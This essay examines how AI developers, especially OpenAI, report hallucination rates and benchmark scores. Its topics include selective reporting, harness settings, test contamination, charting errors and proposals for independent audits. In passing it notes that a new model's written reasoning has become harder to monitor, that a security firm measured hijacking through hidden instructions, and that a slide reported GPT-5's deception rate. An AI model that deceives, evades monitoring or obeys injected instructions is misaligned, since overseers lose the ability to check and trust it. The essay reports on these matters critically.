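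Vectara's detection model is harder to trust. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that an open version of it correctly judged only 52.6% of a difficult set of human-labeled summaries, barely better than chance. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be better, and ordinary summaries are easier to judge. Still, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's team (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) cites the limitations of current detectors as a reason for developing a new method. If the leaderboard's detector misses errors, GPT-5's actual hallucination rate on this test would be higher than the 1.4% reported.

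Vectara also has a commercial interest. It sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations, and its announcement of the harder leaderboard ends by inviting readers to buy them. A test on which leading models make more mistakes helps sell those tools. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and Vectara had good reason to make the test harder because the best models had bunched together at the top. But it kept the new articles private, so outsiders can't check whether they are typical of what businesses use.

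HalluScore avoids one of these problems by having people judge every answer from all 17 models. That is practical for 827 questions with short answers, but much less so for the thousands of claims in HalluHard.

### Results for later models

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, did better on AA-Omniscience. It was released days before the benchmark, came second to Claude 4.1 Opus, and was one of only three models to score above zero. This fits OpenAI's own test from December 2025, in which GPT-5.1 Thinking appears to have made fewer major errors than GPT-5 Thinking without search.

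The scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, answered 57% of the questions correctly and scored 20 on the index, according to an earlier version of the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues' company maintains. GPT-6 Astra led their ranking after its release in September 2026, with a score of 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
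|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 57% | about 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 65% at most | about 21% at most | about 60% at most | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | 43 |

Claude models took the top three places in the accuracy ranking with 67%, 66% and 65%, so Astra can't have answered more than about 65% correctly. To reach an index of 44, it therefore can't have been wrong on more than about 21%.

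GPT-5.5 was wrong less often than GPT-5 because it knew more, but when it didn't know the answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong one. Astra did better than GPT-5 on both measures, with less than half its share of wrong answers and a clearly lower hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues' company has since introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, so scores from different dates may not be fully comparable.

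MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

Invented references have become less common, although the evidence comes from tests that differ in many ways. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 44 papers and got the title, authors, year and journal right for every one. A sample that small can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 7%. Only four of the papers were also on a human expert's list, so a model can cite papers accurately without choosing the ones an expert would.

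A larger test suggests that reasoning helps models name real papers from memory. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. More of the references could be matched to real publications at high effort than at low effort. Fan and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they also checked whether the source supported the claim. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, but rose to 33.5% at medium before falling to 25.7% at high.

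## Why a developer's own figures need independent checks

Outside tests of GPT-5 on tasks similar to OpenAI's mostly agreed with the company's results, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made up its numbers. But a developer can publish a misleading figure without lying. It chooses which tests to run, which settings to use, and which results to release, and it can make mistakes that outsiders can't detect. All of this has happened in recent AI launches. People usually found out because the test was public, but OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations isn't public.

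### How often anyone checks a score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, usually an outsider such as a leaderboard operator. Scores that came only from the developer were most common on tests of AI agents, at 15.1%, and rare on safety tests, at 0.8%.

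Developers supply more of the numbers for the leading models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes these scores as mostly self-reported, with independent checks arriving weeks to months after release. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered scores for 84 leading models and found that about half did not come from the model's own developer. But their sources included launch documents from rival developers, who aren't neutral testers either.

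When several organizations report the same measurement, they often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairings with more than one reporter, so serious disagreement may be less common than 94 in 181. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for differences due to chance.

Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why their results differ from an outsider's. Reuel and colleagues checked 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, looking for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders gave only 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers gave none.

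*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight included a test by a third party. Twenty-two copied some or all of their scores for competing models from other reports, which may have used different test conditions, and only eight reran the competing models under one common setup. OpenAI did better than most in this respect, because it ran GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o itself on the same ChatGPT prompts.

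### Choosing which results to publish

In its launch post for GPT-5, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for models to fix. A note under the results disclosed that OpenAI ran only 477 of them, a fixed subset it had validated on its own infrastructure.

The 23 missing tasks matter because GPT-5's reported lead over Claude Opus 4.1 was small. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude on the full set. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 71.5%, if it failed all 23, to about 76%, if it solved them all. It needed to solve at least 16 to stay ahead of Claude. OpenAI had handled the same problem more openly in April 2025, when it reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the tasks the company could run and 52.1% with the missing ones counted as failures.

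OpenAI left out some of the benchmark's tasks, but it disclosed this and had a technical reason, and there is no sign that it chose them by looking at GPT-5's results. Because the benchmark is public, anyone with the list of omitted tasks can run them and check the effect of leaving them out. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it also left out any of the ChatGPT prompts.

Meta's Llama 4 is a more serious case. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a high rank on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. As Meta mentioned in the small print, the version that earned the rank was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief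 AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) then found that LMArena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 private versions before Llama 4 came out.

Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone moves each version's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 27 will be about 20 points above the true level on average. Meta's gain would have been larger if some versions really were better at winning votes, but then the company should have released one of those.

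Readers can't detect this kind of selection from the published score, however well the developer describes the winning run. They need a record of every version tested and every result, including the ones the company withdrew. OpenAI has also changed its set of hallucination tests from one release to the next. Without a list of all the tests it ran, readers can't tell whether it dropped one because the test was outdated or because the result was disappointing.

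### Settings and model versions

A model's score on the same questions can vary a lot. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work showing that randomness in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points. Changing the harness, the software that passes questions to the model and controls its tools and memory, can move it by more than 5 points.

With GPT-6 Astra, the harness made a difference of 37 points. At its launch in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns the benchmark, had run the model in two ways and published both sets of results the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

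| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

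OpenAI had argued for these settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. With OpenAI's settings, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex use the same settings, so OpenAI has a good case that scores obtained with them better reflect what its customers get.

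A developer's own figures can give an unfair comparison with other models. In the launch post, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a footnote explained only that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement on Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the unequal comparison. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, up from 30.2%.

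The 99.9% was correct, and OpenAI disclosed the difference in settings, but in a place where many readers missed it. People could see the size of the effect only because ARC Prize ran both versions, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for the ChatGPT test. ARC Prize now plans to report both versions for future models.

OpenAI's announcement of o3 led to a similar argument. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and found that it solved about 10%.

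OpenAI hadn't necessarily exaggerated, since the gap came mainly from differences in settings and versions, some of which it had disclosed. It had said in December that the high score came from a setting that used a lot of computing power. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness, and the two tested on different sets of problems; OpenAI used 180 and Epoch used 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed. But a customer who had read the December figure and bought access in April got a model that solved fewer than half as many problems as expected.

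The developer also chooses the grader. In a footnote to the GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI wrote that the usual grader for MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, was GPT-4o, which often misjudged answers, so OpenAI used a reasoning model instead. The change may well have made the scores more accurate. But OpenAI judged GPT-4o's grading from samples it had inspected itself, and readers would need the scores from both graders to know how much the switch helped GPT-5.

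### Leaked questions and training for the test

If a model is trained on a benchmark's questions, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. *Made in Hungary* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. ChatPuli's developers reported that they had put 7,344 prompts from the Hungarian benchmark HuLU into the Hungarian language model's training data, and credited part of the model's improvement to this. The developers of another model, Racka, took their scores from HuLU's public practice questions instead of the hidden test set, and mentioned this only in a table caption.

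Most developers can't say exactly what their models were trained on, because training data contains much of the public web. One way to look for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. OpenAI did this for Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

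Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop. The new test has only 20 flaws, and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. A limit on the number of steps also lowered Sol's score. Still, the 39% is surely a better guide than the 100% to how Astra would do on a flaw it hadn't seen.

SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore had all been public for months or years when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on them, so contamination was possible. There is little sign of it on SimpleQA, where GPT-5 Thinking's accuracy was only one percentage point higher than o3's. A model that had memorized the answers would have scored much higher. The risk is harder to judge for the ChatGPT prompts, because OpenAI may train on users' conversations unless they opt out. A tester would need to know when the test conversations took place and whether OpenAI had excluded them and similar conversations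 from the training data.

FrontierMath raised the same worry for a different reason. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and later admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. O3's score on problems that OpenAI had never seen would be the best evidence either way, and Epoch AI was putting together a set of these.

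A developer can also prepare a model for a test by training it on similar questions instead of the test's own. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, even a limited amount of extra data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of conversations. The companies that appeared on the site most often collected the most data. A model trained on users' questions may really be better at answering them, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of question. To find out, a tester needs new questions from the same source and hidden questions from a different one.

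### Plain mistakes

OpenAI got some of its charts wrong in the video presentation of GPT-5. According to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025), a chart of coding scores showed bars of the same height for o3 (69.1%) and GPT-4o (30.8%), and a taller bar for GPT-5 without reasoning (52.8%). This made GPT-5 without reasoning look better than o3, even though it scored lower.

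An OpenAI slide charting deception rates gave GPT-5's rate on coding tasks as 50.0%, but the rate in the system card is 17%. The slide also drew the bar for 50.0% shorter than the one for 47.4%. The bar made GPT-5 look better than the printed number did, but that number made it look far worse than OpenAI had measured.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the chart errors in the GPT-5 launch a "mega chart screwup", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reports. He explained that the bars were wrong on one slide and the numbers on another. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, published the day after the launch, he blames tired staff and "human error" and says the blog post and system card were accurate. Human error seems believable, since one of the mistakes hurt OpenAI. Viewers noticed the errors at once because the number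 and the bar were on the same slide.

A wrong setting inside a test is much harder to see. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a public test of health questions for clinicians. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results in the system card to correct a "misconfiguration", and the score rose to 64.7%. The error had made Astra look slightly worse, and OpenAI didn't explain what had gone wrong. An outsider who repeated the test and got 64.7% would probably have attributed the 1.3-point difference to chance. Only someone with the original settings and the model's answers could have found the mistake.

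Besides the hallucination rates, some other numbers in Astra's launch post changed during the first day. Forlini found that the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. All the scores OpenAI has given for this test are consistent with a set of 41 problems, so the drop of almost ten points would amount to four problems.

Forlini also reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists the same score at maximum effort, so OpenAI apparently replaced it with the slightly better score at high effort. OpenAI told Forlini that such changes between draft and publication are normal, and it disclosed that it reports the highest score at any effort level. This change looks more like selecting a better score than correcting an error.

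### The case for self-reporting

The best argument for OpenAI's hallucination figures is that only OpenAI has a large, current sample of what people ask ChatGPT. AA-Omniscience and HalluHard instead test GPT-5 on questions that researchers wrote or selected to be hard. There are partial substitutes for OpenAI's sample, such as WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. But these people used the chatbot through a free service run by researchers, so their questions may not be typical, and the collection will become dated. Having the better sample does not require OpenAI to also choose the prompts, supply the grader and calculate the results with no outside observer.

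Self-reported figures are also available on the day of release, when people decide whether to switch models. Vectara published its first GPT-5 results within five days, but the AA-Omniscience results took more than three months. Without the system card, early users would have had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

OpenAI also publishes results that make it look bad. In the Astra launch post, it lists Astra's score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, next to 65.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In the system card, it warns that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. It also lowers Astra's score on HealthBench Professional by 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000, because longer answers tend to earn more points. Without this adjustment, the score would be 68.2%. For GPT-5, it reported only a slight improvement on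 SimpleQA.

A company that wanted only to impress would have left out its poor results, and OpenAI did publish some. But it put the 45% and 80% reductions in its launch post and showed only in a chart that GPT-5 Main did worse than GPT-4o on LongFact and FActScore. Most people read only the headline, so they won't see the chart. We also know only about the bad results that OpenAI chose to publish.

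OpenAI published its grading instructions for LongFact and FActScore, which is more than many developers do. Researchers can read them, find weaknesses and use them to grade other models. But OpenAI withheld the instructions for its ChatGPT test, where they would have been most useful.

OpenAI admitted the chart errors within a day and recorded the HealthBench correction in a public change log at the top of the system card. But Forlini had to compare archived copies of the launch post to find what had changed. OpenAI also never explained why GPT-5 Thinking's error rates changed so much between August and December, so readers can't tell whether one set of figures was a mistake.

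The risk of being caught probably keeps developers honest on public benchmarks. If OpenAI had claimed an error rate of 10% on SimpleQA, someone would have run the questions within a week. That deterrent is much weaker for the ChatGPT test.

### What an independent check would take

An independent evaluator could check that test without OpenAI publishing any conversations. The evaluator could work inside OpenAI's systems under a confidentiality agreement, using conversations with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI already removes such details for some of its own tests. The evaluator should draw the sample, because otherwise readers would still have to trust OpenAI that the prompts are representative.

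People would then need to check some of the grader's work, above all the answers it passed. If they checked 300 of GPT-5 Thinking's answers in which the grader had found no major error, and found none themselves, they could be 95% confident that the grader had missed a major error in at most about 1% of such answers. At 7.5 claims per answer, they would have to check about 2,250 claims. This would take one person about 190 hours, or five working weeks, at the pace of the two postgraduates in Fan and colleagues' study. Checking o3's answers in the same way would show whether the grader was equally strict with both models. The cost would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

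The evaluator would also need the exact models that OpenAI tested. OpenAI offers dated versions of many models in its API, but the models in ChatGPT can change while their names stay the same, as GPT-5 Instant did in October 2025. OpenAI would have to keep each tested version available at least until the check was finished.

To prevent selection, the developer could register a test plan before running any tests, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. The plan would fix the number of prompts, the baseline, the settings and the definition of a major error, and commit the company to publishing the result whether or not it was favorable. This isn't yet normal practice in AI. Reuel and colleagues included a field for such a plan in their records of 635 benchmarks, and it was empty for all of them. That field is new, so some plans may exist that nobody has linked to.

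*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a system for checking self-reported results on a large scale. Developers would submit their raw scores, settings and checks for contamination, and an independent reviewer would examine each submission. Another evaluator would then rerun 2% of the submissions, including at least one from each organization per cycle, and flag any result outside the reported margin of error.

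Even a small chance of a rerun would discourage false figures and could catch mistakes like the one on HealthBench. But the evaluator would rerun each test from the developer's materials, so a biased choice of questions would produce the same biased result. OpenAI also gave no margins of error for GPT-5's hallucination rates, so this scheme would have nothing to compare a rerun with.

Predicting results may be an easier way to decide which ones to check first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's scores on different benchmarks are so closely related that a few predict the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. A reported score far above the prediction would deserve a closer look. However, the method can't detect small exaggerations, and it relies on public scores that may be too high. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos generally kept the figure from the launch post.

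Hidden questions protect against leaks and against training for the test, but they are hard to keep hidden because an evaluator testing a closed model has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize accurately calls its main question set "semi-private". OpenAI agrees to keep none of the data from some API customers, and evaluators could insist on the same terms.

Independent checks also need funding. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows that even a useful project can lose trust when the company being tested pays for it and few people know. A reasonable arrangement would be for several companies, or a government, to pay into a common fund. Testers would receive a fee that doesn't depend on the results and have a guaranteed right to publish them.

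### Who checks now

ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already do some of this checking by testing new models on questions they control. They can show whether a developer's overall claims are right, but not whether its internal figures are accurate.

Developers give some outsiders deeper access, mainly to test for severe risks. In the GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of testing related to biological weapons with partners that included CAISI and the UK AISI, the American and British government institutes that test AI models. For Astra, the security company Gray Swan measured how often attackers could hijack the model with hidden instructions. OpenAI named no outside partner for its hallucination tests at either launch.

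The closest thing to an outside check on accuracy in the GPT-5 launch post is a comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version that reasons for longer. External experts compared the two models' answers to more than 1,000 difficult work-related prompts, and OpenAI reported that Pro made 22% fewer major errors. Using human experts avoids the problems of an AI grader, but OpenAI ran the study itself and didn't explain in the post how the experts defined a major error.

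### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. OpenAI has signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to meet them. The code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, commits developers to test for severe risks and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. It lists four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

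Developers also have to consider other large-scale dangers, but a wrong date or an invented reference is unlikely to count as one. They document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them under the transparency chapter. Neither chapter requires an outsider to confirm a hallucination rate. The AI Act does require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but a general chatbot isn't automatically classed as high-risk.

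California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on severe harm. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no provision on claims about everyday accuracy. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar focus.

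Older consumer protection laws come closer to covering hallucination rates. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company that sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. It denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, if it advertises such a figure again, it has to explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. OpenAI has not explained its 45% and 80% figures that fully, because it hasn't published its definition of a major error.
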